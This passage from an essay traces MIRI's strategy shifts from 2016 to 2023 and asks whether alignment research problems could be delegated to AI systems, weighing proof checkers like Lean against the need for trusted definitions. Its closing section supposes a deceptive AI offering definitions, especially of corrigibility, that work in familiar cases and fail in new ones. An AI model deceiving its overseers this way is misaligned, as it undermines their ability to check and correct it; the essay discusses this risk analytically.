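If the new framing changed what researchers chose to do, their work should have changed after late 2018 for reasons connected with the framing. The largest changes at MIRI have other explanations:

| Year | Change | Reasons MIRI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About half of research time goes to the machine learning agenda | Methods like current machine learning might be enough for general intelligence |
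| 2017 | A new, engineering-heavy programme begins | Promising ideas, more money, work for engineers, fast progress in AI |
| 2018 | Most results stay private by default | Speed, concentration, risk of advancing AI capabilities |
| 2020 | MIRI stops concentrating on the 2017 programme | Progress is too slow |
| 2023 | Policy and communications take priority over research | Little hope of a technical solution in time; a more receptive public |

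MIRI announced the first of these changes more than two years before the restatement. The 2017 programme also preceded it, and Fallenstein had begun that programme's predecessor around 2015. So Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote the 2014 agenda, were developing other ideas while Demski and Garrabrant restated the old problems. The tone may have changed partly because different people were writing.

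According to the 2018 update, MIRI had enough funding to pursue new directions alongside agent foundations. The new programme was also easier to staff, because it could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas MIRI's earlier work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI also thought it needed to move quickly, because many of its staff were alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning.

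In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI did not then return to agent foundations as its central programme. In 2022 Bensinger wrote that MIRI as a whole had diversified away from the 2014 agenda years earlier, although Garrabrant, Demski and others still worked on related problems. Bensinger believed that Garrabrant saw embedded agency less as an agenda than as a cluster of related confusions.

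In January 2024, MIRI announced that it had changed its strategy in 2023. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it expected to give policy and communications a higher priority than research. At least one person at MIRI disagreed, arguing that research was still what the organisation did best. One reason for the change was that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected. Another was that most of its researchers, polled in autumn 2023, expected artificial general intelligence within ten years, with a median estimate of nine. Policymakers and the public had also responded better to warnings about extinction than MIRI had predicted. None of these reasons depends on whether embedded agency is a puzzle or a strategy.

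The framing is more likely to have affected individual researchers. Garrabrant went on to publish "Cartesian Frames" in 2020 and "Finite Factored Sets" in 2021, and neither subject appears by name on the 2014 or 2018 list, as one would expect if he was reasoning forwards from a confusion. But the 2018 framing may have come from the way he already worked. MIRI's secrecy also makes the comparison harder, since outsiders can see only the research it chose to publish.

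### Leaving the problems to AI

The difference in purpose may matter more now that AI systems do mathematical research. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they thought people could not safely leave to AI. Demski and Garrabrant didn't return to this criterion in their closing argument, and curiosity alone gives a researcher no reason to prefer problems that meet it.

Soares and Fallenstein had two arguments for the criterion. First, they wrote in the retitled agenda that people could not safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent with incentives to deceive its programmers. Second, they argued that people need to know what to ask for. Someone who understands ideal Bayesian inference could ask an AI for better approximations to it. Someone without probability theory could ask only for good ways to revise confidence in claims, and would have much more trouble telling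 whether the AI had done what they wanted.

By 2026 AI systems were producing original mathematics, some of it with proofs that a computer can check. These results weaken Soares and Fallenstein's argument about trust. Their claim that people can delegate no AI problem to a deceptive system is too strong, because some of these problems can be stated exactly. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, even if the system that wrote them is deceptive. People could therefore ask an AI the open question of how long a proof search two bounded FairBots need before they cooperate, or whether Wyeth and Hutter's variant of AIXI would ever produce the action sequences that stop it from learning.

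The argument about knowing what to ask for holds up better. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe what people care about. Someone could define "embed" in a way that makes naturalized induction easy, and Lean would accept the resulting proof. Most of the problems on both lists still lack agreed definitions. Much of the progress on logical uncertainty since 2014 came from finding the right criterion, which logical inductors satisfy.

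An AI could propose definitions too, and judging a definition may be easier than inventing one. If a machine had offered early gamblers the axioms of probability, the gamblers could have tested the axioms on puzzles whose answers they knew. But a system with a reason to mislead people could offer a definition that gives the right answer in every familiar case and fails in an unfamiliar one. This danger is greatest for corrigibility, because people would be asking a system to define when they could still correct it.

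Soares and Fallenstein allowed for delegating research to early smarter-than-human systems that people had good reason to trust. By 2023, Soares and Yudkowsky thought that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to more intelligent people.
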